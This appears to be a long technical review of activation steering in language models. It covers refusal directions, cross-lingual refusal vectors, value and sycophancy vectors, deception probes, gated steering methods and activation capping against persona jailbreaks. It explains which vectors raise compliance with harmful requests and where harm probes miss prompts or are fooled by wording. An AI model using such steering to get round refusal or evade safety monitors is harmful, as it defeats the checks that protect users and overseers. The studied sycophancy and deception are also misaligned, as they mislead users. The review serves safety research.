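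The representation of harm also appears more stable under further training than refusal. Fine-tuning that made models accept harmful requests left it largely unchanged. In Qwen2, a detector based on this representation recognized 75 per cent of persuasively phrased harmful requests, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to link the harm and refusal directions more closely, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

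### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions of directions that control refusal. They used optimization to search for several perpendicular directions such that every combination with non-negative weights also controlled refusal. The set of these combinations is called a cone. Every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions in a cone worked poorly, especially in small models.

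A cone does not necessarily mean that a model has several separate mechanisms. With *K* = 5 and *r* = 0, the averaging formula gives √(1/5), or about 0.45, so adding any of five perpendicular directions could still push one shared control. But removing one of them would leave 80 per cent of the activity along that control, whereas removing the directions Wollschläger and colleagues found often had a large effect. This is partly because later layers link the directions. When the team removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activation vectors in later layers also aligned less with the other.

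Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for directions without this link, so that removing one barely changed the model's alignment with the others at any layer. They found several that still affected refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of these directions added up, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism. The existence of such directions doesn't show that the model relies on them in ordinary use, and the same is true of the vectors that Hewitt searched for. The team did show that changing the text of a request could alter activity along one of the directions.

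On XSTest, their optimized directions also produced more refusals of harmful requests than the difference of means did, at the same rate of over-refusal. The trade-off that Joad and colleagues found for all 11 directions may therefore come partly from how they built them. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a dominant refusal direction that weaker ones strengthen or suppress, including directions for role-play and hypothetical stories. Context could then influence a shared control without replacing it.

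### Refusal in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages, so they would have a high parallelism score. Adding the English refusal vector to Gemma 2 9B reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages. The main exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell from 58 to 28 per cent.

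Models still complied with harmful requests more often in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 per cent of them in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to how poorly the models separate harmful from harmless requests outside English. A request that the model doesn't detect as harmful won't activate the shared refusal direction.

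*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extends the test to three languages with less training data, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Language | Unsteered | With the English refusal vector |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 88 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92 | 43 |

Ivanova concludes that the English vector has only a limited effect in Bashkir and Tajik, but much of the difference from Belarusian arises because the model hardly refused in those two languages to begin with. The vector lowered the log-odds of complying by about 3.4 in Belarusian, 2.4 in Bashkir and 2.7 in Tajik. By this rough measure, its effect in Bashkir and Tajik was at least two thirds as strong as in Belarusian.

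Vectors built from Bashkir and Tajik requests were much less reliable, even in their own languages, although the Tajik one clearly affected refusal in Belarusian. If a model rarely refuses in a language, the difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests contains little related to refusal. The Bashkir and Tajik directions pointed well away from the English one, yet the English vector still worked in both languages. The later layers evidently respond to much the same refusal signal in each language, even where the model seldom produces it.

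A largely shared direction controls whether a model refuses, while more context-specific components control why and how. Adding the shared direction raised refusals in nearly every category and language tested, so it comes closer to a global control than the truth directions that reverse with negation or during a conversation. But it also raises refusals of harmless requests. To make a model refuse only what it should, an engineer also needs a test for harm to determine when to add the direction, and the recognition of harm varies more with the kind of risk and the language.

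## Directions for moral and personal values

A single value is harder to steer in isolation than refusal because values are related to one another. People who care a lot about tradition tend to care less about novelty, so a steering vector for one may well move the other. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values predicts which values should move together, and several teams have used it to test steering vectors.

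### Schwartz's circle as a test

Schwartz's theory has ten values, each defined by the goal behind it. Nine of them fall into four groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction (freedom to think and act for oneself), stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (success by social standards), power (control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | security (safety and stability), tradition (keeping customs), conformity (obeying rules and not upsetting others) |
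| Self-transcendence | benevolence (care for people close to oneself), universalism (concern for all people and for nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between the first two groups. The values form a circle in the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible, while those on opposite sides of the circle conflict, so openness to change conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence. If a steering vector captures what a value means to people, steering towards that value should also strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposites.

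In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this with a finer version of the circle, which has 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. The theory predicts a cosine of 0.95 between the vectors for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The team collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expressed a value and one neutral answer, and compared seven ways of making vectors. Four start from differences between activations, as Contrastive Activation Addition does. The other three search for a vector that makes the desired answers more probable. The table shows results for two base models. "Match" is the rank correlation between the measured and predicted cosines, and "gain" is the rise, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the answer expressing the value.

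| Way of making the vector | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Llama 3.1-8B | Gain, Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From activation differences | 0.27 to 0.51 | 9.4 to 11.7 | 0.31 to 0.50 | 6.6 to 19.9 |
| By optimizing the answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | 5.5 to 9.6 | −0.05 to 0.11 | 6.0 to 7.5 |

In Qwen, a test of the target value alone would barely distinguish the best optimized vectors from the activation-based ones, even though the relations among the optimized vectors hardly resemble the human circle. In Llama, three of the four activation-based methods had more than twice the gain of any optimized one, so the claim that both kinds steer equally well holds only for Qwen. A stronger effect on the target doesn't fully explain why the activation-based methods match the human circle better, because the fourth gained only 6.6 points in Llama and still had a match of 0.31.

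Abootorabi and colleagues also steered towards each value and measured the change in all the others. As the geometry predicted, activation-based vectors helped compatible values more than opposing ones, but optimized vectors shifted related values in ways that had little relation to the circle. The analysis subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each target value. A vector that raised all 20 values, with neighbouring values rising most, could therefore score well without weakening any opposing value.

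The match was weaker in chat models, the kind that people use. For Contrastive Activation Addition, it fell from 0.46 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 0.24 in the chat version. Among base models, it rose with size, from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. Paraphrasing every question and answer preserved the difference between the two kinds of method, so the difference doesn't seem to come from wording.

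### What a vector shares with its neighbours

Abootorabi and colleagues also subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before comparing them, which removes whatever the vectors have in common. Steering with one of the original vectors also adds this common part, which can be most of the vector. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations when it was told to apply the framework and when it was told simply to decide and give reasons.

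They scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. In all three models, explicit instructions raised the requested framework's score relative to its rival's by three quarters of a point to a full point. The vectors changed both scores similarly. In the main experiment, replacing one vector with the other changed the target framework's score by less than a twelfth of a point on average, and at the higher strength the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in between a twentieth and a third of pairs.

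The vectors for the two ethical frameworks differed in only 5 to 8 per cent of their squared length, which implies a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90. The rest was mostly a general request to apply some ethical framework. A vector made from the difference between the two worked better, but even at high strength it achieved at most 40 per cent of the effect of an instruction before the text deteriorated too much. The method itself can work, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which share much less, each moved answers towards their own tone.

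Moral content can also affect judgements that have nothing to do with ethics. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote sentences about 17 good, bad and neutral acts, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The same correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B, 0.33 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a correct sentence about paying for clean water in villages. The closed models in the study gave grammar ratings close to people's.

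In a second set of sentences, the same acts took place near a cheap or an expensive object, such as a watch. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with morality and only 0.30 with the object's price. For GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model, the correlations were 0.46 with morality and 0.61 with price. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on grammar because the models' ratings were compared with retail prices, not people's ratings. The models also rated whole sentences, so they may have included the value of donating a kidney as well as the value of the watch.

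Cho and colleagues then intervened on the moral direction, which they had computed from other sentences about good and bad acts. Ordinary directional ablation had no reliable effect, so they reversed the component along the direction by subtracting it twice. At the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to 0.55, and grammar ratings also moved closer to people's. Results were similar for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. But the intervention made moral judgement worse, lowering its correlation with human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68 in Qwen's middle layers.

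The improvement from reversing the moral component is slightly odd. If a rating is *p* + *m*, where *p* depends on price, *m* depends on morality, and the two are unrelated, then reversing the moral component gives *p* − *m*, which tracks price no better than *p* + *m* does. The improvement suggests that moral information also reached the rating by other routes, and that the reversed component cancelled some of it. This would also explain why removing the direction once was not enough.

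Entanglement between values is different from entanglement with context. Suppose a model's grammar score is *g* + 0.5*m*, where *g* measures grammaticality and *m* measures morality. Immoral sentences get lower scores, but correcting an error adds the same amount to every sentence, and a grammar vector can work equally well on all of them. If the score is instead *g* + 0.5*gm*, the same correction adds more when the sentence is moral, and the effect of steering may vary too. The correlations Cho and colleagues report are evidence of the first, additive kind of influence. Xu and Sun's result also concerns what a vector controls. A vector that promotes ethical reasoning in general could do so equally reliably in every context.

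### Several values at once

Real requests often involve several values, some of them in conflict. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tried to get ten models to express or reject particular values, strongly or slightly, mainly by prompting them. Activation-based methods gave only limited control. When a prompt targeted two similar values, the effects roughly added up. When models were told to reject two opposing values, such as conformity and hedonism, one often fell sharply while the other fell only slightly or rose. With five targets, the value that models were told to promote most strongly largely determined the result, and instructions to reject other values mostly weakened those values without reversing them.

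Adding vectors could produce the same asymmetry without a nonlinear interaction. Suppose the vectors for two opposite values lie along the same line, one at 2 and the other at −1. Subtracting both gives −2 + 1 = −1, which lowers the first value and raises the second. Lowering either value raises its opposite, so subtracting both vectors suppresses only the value with the longer one.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used requests for advice in which values conflicted to compare steering with fine-tuning. They wrote 1,501 such scenarios with a language model's help and took 152 value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. For each person and scenario, a classifier identified the relevant values, and the system promoted the two of these that mattered most to that person. It named the two values in the prompt, added their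 steering vectors, or switched on small sets of extra weights, one set per value, trained on preferred and rejected answers. The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Match" is the rank correlation between the person's priorities and the values another model identified in the advice.

| Method | Match | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 |
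| Prompt with the full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering and prompt with selected values | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning and prompt with selected values | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Steering alone did worse than a well-chosen prompt on both measures, and fine-tuning beat steering with or without the prompt. Adding steering to the prompt clearly helped, but it made the reasoning somewhat worse. That decline may be smaller than it looks, since human raters gave the combination of fine-tuning and prompting 3.88 for reasoning, while the automatic judge gave it 3.41.

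People who cared most about power and achievement got the worst match from every method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that it is harder to steer chat models against their default leaning towards caring, cautious advice. An automatic judge may also rate the gains higher than a reader would. When people rated from 1 to 6 how strongly the advice expressed the selected values, the prompt raised the average only from 4.44 to 4.62. They did not rate steered answers this way.

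### Values from training and values from a prompt

A model can express a value because of its training or because a prompt asks it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested whether the same directions are involved in both cases. Models answered 26,334 real user questions, first with no instruction about values and then with an instruction to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each set, the researchers took the difference in average activations between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't. This gave an "intrinsic" vector from the uninstructed answers and a "prompted" vector from the instructed ones.

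The two vectors for each value overlapped, and both worked outside the setting that produced them. The team built them from English text and applied them to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it answered Schwartz's questionnaire in five languages. The table gives the average rise in score across the ten values, on the questionnaire's six-point scale.

| Vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
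|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.37 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.29 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 1.49 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.95 |

Even in the weakest language, each vector kept more than 60 per cent of its English effect. Both vectors also raised the target values when the model answered the questionnaire in its own words, resolved written dilemmas, or rated how closely replies to real users matched its own views. This is the best evidence so far for broadly usable value vectors. But Han and colleagues chose the layer and strength using the questionnaire, which favours results on that test, and an average over ten values can hide a failure on one of them.

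The vectors' unshared parts had different effects. After the team removed the component along the intrinsic vector, the prompted vector kept 73 per cent of its average effect on the multiple-choice questionnaire, but only 50 per cent on the free-form version. When they instead removed the component along the prompted vector, the intrinsic vector kept 27 and 49 per cent. The prompted vector may do better on the questionnaire partly because it also makes the model more obedient. Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one gave similar directions for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Adding the average of these directions made models follow unrelated instructions more closely, such as those about grammatical gender in translations, and comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused.

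A benevolence vector built by telling a model to be benevolent may therefore also add a general tendency to obey. Intrinsic vectors contain less of this tendency and produced more varied wording. They are safer when a model must express a value and still refuse some requests, although their effects on the questionnaire were somewhat smaller.

### The same value in a different setting

Only experiments that keep the value fixed and change the setting give direct evidence about context entanglement. Han and colleagues did this by testing across languages and formats. Abootorabi, Cho, Kim, and Xu and their colleagues mostly changed the value instead. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used many scenarios but did not break down the effect of a single value vector by scenario type.

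Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, varied the social setting. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression. They turned survey questions into 600 two-option dilemmas set in families, workplaces or legal affairs. They built vectors for self-expression in each setting and tested them in all three settings, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

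Llama responded similarly in every setting. Gemma also moved strongly along the traditional-secular dimension, especially in legal dilemmas. In Qwen, the shifts in workplace and legal dilemmas went in opposite directions and partly cancelled in the average. The effects could differ in size simply because the team measured probabilities, which change less near 0 or 1, but this can't explain opposite signs if the vector pushes every answer the same way. Leakage between the two dimensions also depended on the setting. For each unit Gemma moved along the intended dimension, it moved 0.56 units along the other in family dilemmas and 0.88 in workplace dilemmas. Some leakage is expected because the two dimensions have a correlation of 0.47 across countries.

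A single vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can work reasonably well in one model and poorly in another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared a vector for sycophancy about facts with one for sycophancy about opinions. In the Gemma model tested, their cosine similarity was 0.84, and each vector worked about as well on the other kind of question as on its own. In the Llama model tested, the cosine similarity was −0.11. Steering there could move the rate of sycophancy about facts over a range of 22 percentage points with the facts vector, but only 11 with the opinions vector. For sycophancy about opinions, the range was 59 points with the opinions vector and 19 with the facts vector.

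Steering a model against sycophancy could also make it less willing to agree with users who are right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were similar in early layers but nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a cosine of about 0.07. Flattering praise had its own direction throughout. This separation might let an engineer remove one behavior and keep the others, but the steering direction examined in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) overlapped almost equally with the activity for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts.

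Most of the evidence on honesty comes from probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. Each transferred well to the other four types, but poorly to sycophantic lies and to cases where the truth differed from what the user expected. A probe trained on all these domains together worked in every one, nearly as well as the best specialized probes. The model therefore has a direction that separates truth from falsehood across these domains, but training on a single domain doesn't find it.

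A probe can fail in a new setting even if the model still represents the truth. The probe may have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, as Lampinen and colleagues suspected when opposite day reversed their factuality and ethics directions. An instruction to deceive can then push the probe's score below chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) relates this problem to Bürger and colleagues' work on negation, treating the instruction to deceive like the word "not". It recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts, and scoring one fixed direction in every condition before concluding that the representation has changed. Such training does not fully solve the problem, since Lampinen and colleagues' retrained probe still reversed in other conversations.

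Better probes would not settle whether an honesty vector works in every situation. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tested probes and steering on models' instructed and unprompted lies, and found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it did not always go together. A developer worried about unprompted lies should therefore test the vector on unprompted lies, even though instructed ones are much easier to collect.

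### Questionnaire answers and conduct

For values, it particularly matters whether a direction that affects how a model describes itself also affects its choices. For risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues found largely separate directions for self-description and choice. Han and colleagues got more encouraging results when they also tested their vectors on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records harmful conduct. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. The vectors may have carried over to conduct because they came from answers to users' questions rather than from self-descriptions.

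Questionnaires also have problems. When Dang, Kieu and Masud asked the models survey questions directly, giving Llama a fuller description of the person to imitate raised its refusals from 10 to 30 per cent, and 40 per cent of Qwen's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10. Dilemmas with two options avoid this, but they don't measure quite the same thing. The team gave 65 people in Vietnam the survey questions and matching dilemmas, and survey answers significantly predicted choices for only six of the ten topics.

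People's priorities also depend on the situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compared questionnaire scores with the values that participants said mattered in concrete situations. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but gave self-direction more weight on personal life choices (0.361 to 0.115). Some of this difference reflects which values a topic brings up, so it doesn't show that anyone's underlying values changed. But a model that increased conformity by the same amount in both areas would not imitate these people well, even if the vector worked perfectly, so the right amount of steering for personal and cultural values depends on the question.

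## Steering only when a condition is met

Adding a refusal vector at the same strength to every input can make a model more cautious, but not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a model that refuses whenever its refusal score is above 0 might get two of four requests wrong.

| Request | Original score | Add 1.5 to all | Subtract 1.5 from all | Add 1.5 if harmful, subtract 1.5 if benign |
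|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Harmful, answered (wrong) | −1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Benign, answered | −3 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Benign, refused (wrong) | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Adding 1.5 to every score makes the model refuse both harmful requests, but it still refuses a benign one. Subtracting 1.5 makes it answer both benign requests, but it still answers a harmful one. No constant corrects both errors, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the wrongly refused request 2 points above the wrongly answered one. In a real model, the later layers may turn the same vector into a larger shift for some requests than for others, but nothing ensures that the harmful ones get the larger shift.

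The last column is correct for all four requests. If *c* is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a benign one, the score changes by 1.5*c*, so the change depends on the input. "Refuse if harmful" is therefore an interaction between harm and refusal. It needs a gate, which is a test for when to apply the vector, even if the refusal direction is the same in every context. The gate resembles the cue in Mante and colleagues' experiment, which determined whether the motion of the dots influenced the monkey's choice. Unlike the cue, the gate is added from outside by an engineer.

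### Switching a vector on or choosing its sign

An early gate was conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Besides the steering vector *v*, it uses a condition vector *c* that represents a kind of request, such as harmful ones. The rule is

*h* → *h* + α*v* if sim(*h*, *c*) > θ, and *h* → *h* otherwise,

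where sim is the cosine between *h* and its projection onto *c*. If *h* = (3, 4) and *c* = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the cosine is 0.6, so the gate opens at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. At some layers the comparison works better the other way round, with the gate opening below the threshold.

To find the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over each prompt and took the main axis along which the averages varied. They then searched for the layer, the threshold, and the side of the threshold on which to steer that best balanced misses and false alarms. For Hermes 2 Pro, this meant adding the refusal vector when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. The next table shows the percentage of new prompts that each of three models refused.

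| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The same vector increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts when it was applied without the gate. With the gate, the models' refusal rates were close to those of the safety-trained Llama 2-13B-Chat, which refused 88.4 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.0 per cent of the harmless ones. But the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and harmless requests that sound alarming would have been a harder test.

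A gate can also set the vector's sign. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models whether short arguments were logically valid. Believable content misled the models, as in "All apples are edible fruits; all apples are fruits; therefore all edible fruits are fruits", where the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Steering with a negative strength improved accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive strength improved it on invalid ones. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no fixed strength gave a better balance of accuracy and bias than no steering.

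Their method, K-CAST, stores the activation vectors of labelled training arguments. For a new argument it finds the *k* most similar stored vectors and takes a majority vote *y*, which is +1 for valid and −1 for invalid. It then replaces *h* with

*h* − *y*α*v*.

This raised Llama's accuracy from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent, compared with 81.0 for a version of CAST that also chose the sign. Llama's content effect, an average of the accuracy gaps between kinds of argument, fell from 17.5 to 4.0 points. Qwen's accuracy stayed at 85.3 per cent, while its content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2 points.

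However, the vote already answers the question put to the model, so a program that printed the vote and ignored the model's answer might have done just as well. The gain in Llama shows that its activations contain information about validity that it doesn't fully use in its answers, and that steering can make the answers better match that information. It doesn't show that the same gate would improve reasoning on a task without labelled examples. Valentino and colleagues measured side effects and transfer to other reasoning tasks only for fixed steering, which made ordinary text 2 to 12 per cent harder for the models to predict.

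### Scaling by token and by coordinate

A hard switch treats a borderline input in the same way as a clear one. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), replaces the switch with a number between 0 and 1, computed separately for each token and layer. With an ordinary steering vector, the method changes *h* to

*h* + *g*(*h*)α*v*, where *g*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)).

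The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from a probe trained to tell unwanted text from neutral text. A token gets 95 per cent of the vector if *w* · *h* + *b* is 3, half if it is 0, and 5 per cent if it is −3.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used the method to reduce toxic language, training each gate on just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. To compare methods fairly, they set each one to the strength that gave the least toxicity within two limits. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5 per cent, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, could fall by at most 3 per cent. The table gives the percentage of toxic output, with MMLU accuracy in brackets.

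| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 (60.8) | 18.5 (53.1) | 29.4 (74.2) |
| Global steering | 13.7 (60.0) | 4.5 (51.8) | 14.2 (73.1) |
| CAST | 11.5 (59.1) | 14.1 (53.1) | 11.1 (74.3) |
| Global steering with DSAS gate | 8.6 (59.8) | 3.5 (51.8) | 9.8 (73.0) |

Adding the DSAS gate to global steering cut the remaining toxicity by 23 to 37 per cent, with about the same loss of accuracy, but slowed text generation by 2 to 6 per cent. Gating does not always improve on global steering, however. In Gemma, CAST cut toxicity by only about a quarter, compared with three quarters for global steering, and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, as one would expect if its gate seldom opened.

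A DSAS gate that learns nothing useful outputs about 0.5 everywhere, so it steers globally at half strength. This failure is fairly harmless, but a gate whose outputs are wrongly close to 0 or 1 can barely steer where it should or steer at nearly full strength where it shouldn't.

CAST and DSAS apply the whole vector, even though some of its coordinates may have little to do with toxicity or may already have suitable values. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) address this in *GAPS* by adding two tests for each coordinate:

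*h* → *h* + α*g*(*h*) [*m* ⊙ *p*(*h*) ⊙ *v*].

Here *g* is the gate from CAST or DSAS, ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and the entries of *m* and *p* are 0 or 1. The entries of *m* are fixed in advance, with a 1 for each coordinate whose values reliably differ between toxic and harmless examples. The entries of *p* are recomputed for every token, and a coordinate gets a 1 only if its current value is more likely in toxic text than in harmless text.

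If a coordinate averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with the same spread in both, the boundary for *p* is at 1. The steering vector's entry for that coordinate is 0 − 2 = −2. A value of 1.6 becomes −0.4 at full strength, while a value of 0.4 does not change.

Under the same kind of budget, these tests lowered toxicity further in both models.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B, toxic output (%) | Qwen3 1.7B, toxic output (%) |
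|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 |

For the best result, 0.48 per cent in Gemma, perplexity rose from 16.06 to 16.54, and the average probability of the correct MMLU answer fell from 0.586 to 0.569. Most of the improvement came from *p*, the test that depends on the current token. The gains were smaller when Fereidouni and colleagues tried to stop the models from mentioning everyday concepts such as babies or balloons. In Gemma, DSAS left 68 per cent of the original mentions, and GAPS reduced that to 53 per cent.

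GAPS relies on individual coordinates of the residual stream, which in theory have no special status. It would treat a rotated copy of a model differently from the original, even though the two behave identically. CAST's cosine and DSAS's probe avoid this problem because they could be rotated with the model. GAPS's success in two models is therefore weaker evidence that it would work in a third than the same success would be for a gate based on directions.

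### Limits along one axis

Some interventions need no separate detector, because the same direction determines both when to act and what to change. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted each model's average activation vector for these characters from its average for normal behaviour as an assistant. They used the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, to measure how far a model has moved from its default persona.

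Their intervention, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the position along this axis. With *v* as the axis, scaled to length 1, it changes *h* to

*h* − *v* min(*v* · *h* − τ, 0).

If *v* · *h* is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the formula leaves *h* unchanged. If *v* · *h* is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3*v*, which raises *v* · *h* to 5. The correction is larger when the model has drifted further below τ.

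Lu and colleagues tried four values of τ and got the best results with the 25th percentile of the positions in their recorded answers. This value was close to the average for normal assistant answers, so the cap probably makes small changes to many of those too. They applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The main test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. These succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time in the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At that rate, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks would still work. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold using these tests, so the result may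 be overstated.

They also replayed several long conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusion that they had awakened a conscious AI, but responded more cautiously when capped. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that role-play caused the reversals they found in a conversation on the same subject. Capping might prevent some of those reversals, but neither team tested this.

A cap on the refusal score can't implement "refuse if harmful", because raising every score below 0.5 to 0.5 would make the model refuse all four requests in the opening example. Capping the Assistant Axis works because a model in its default persona already handles most harmful requests well. Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to only 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the same questions.

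Distance from the assistant persona is only a rough guide to harm, however. Qwen moved about equally far from the assistant when playing an angel and when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. The cap would correct both by about the same amount, so it may make the angel less convincing even when the user wants a harmless story.

### When the gate is wrong

Most of these gates are probes, and a probe can fail in a new context even if the steering vector still works there. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the training datasets, but recognized only 0 to 43 per cent of harmful prompts from two unfamiliar sets. They also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless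 questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

The probes had partly learned the form of the prompts. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of the prompts. Rewording these harmless prompts removed most of the false alarms. Each probe was trained on only one harmful dataset and one harmless one, which made such shortcuts easy to learn. A gate trained on more varied data should therefore do better.

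The experiments with gated steering provide only limited tests of this kind. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained their gates on one collection of toxic prompts and measured toxicity on another, so the DSAS results cover a change of dataset but not of task. Lee and colleagues tried four unfamiliar categories, including gambling and malware, in models set to refuse everything except one permitted subject. The models refused many of these requests, but refusal is the default for anything unfamiliar in this setting, so the result doesn't show that a gate for harm would recognize a new kind of harm.

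Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the normal assistant state of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Only the English state lay above the activation-capping threshold calibrated in English. In the other 30 languages, the cap would alter the model's ordinary, harmless behaviour, especially in languages with little training data.

The direction transferred across languages much better than the threshold. Yoo and colleagues steered the model along the axis in nine languages during a role-play jailbreak. Strong steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers from 51 to 23 per cent. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the rate by only about 2 percentage points, although the cosine between the two axes could be as low as 0.38. An engineer could therefore keep the English direction for this purpose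 but would need to set a new threshold for each language.

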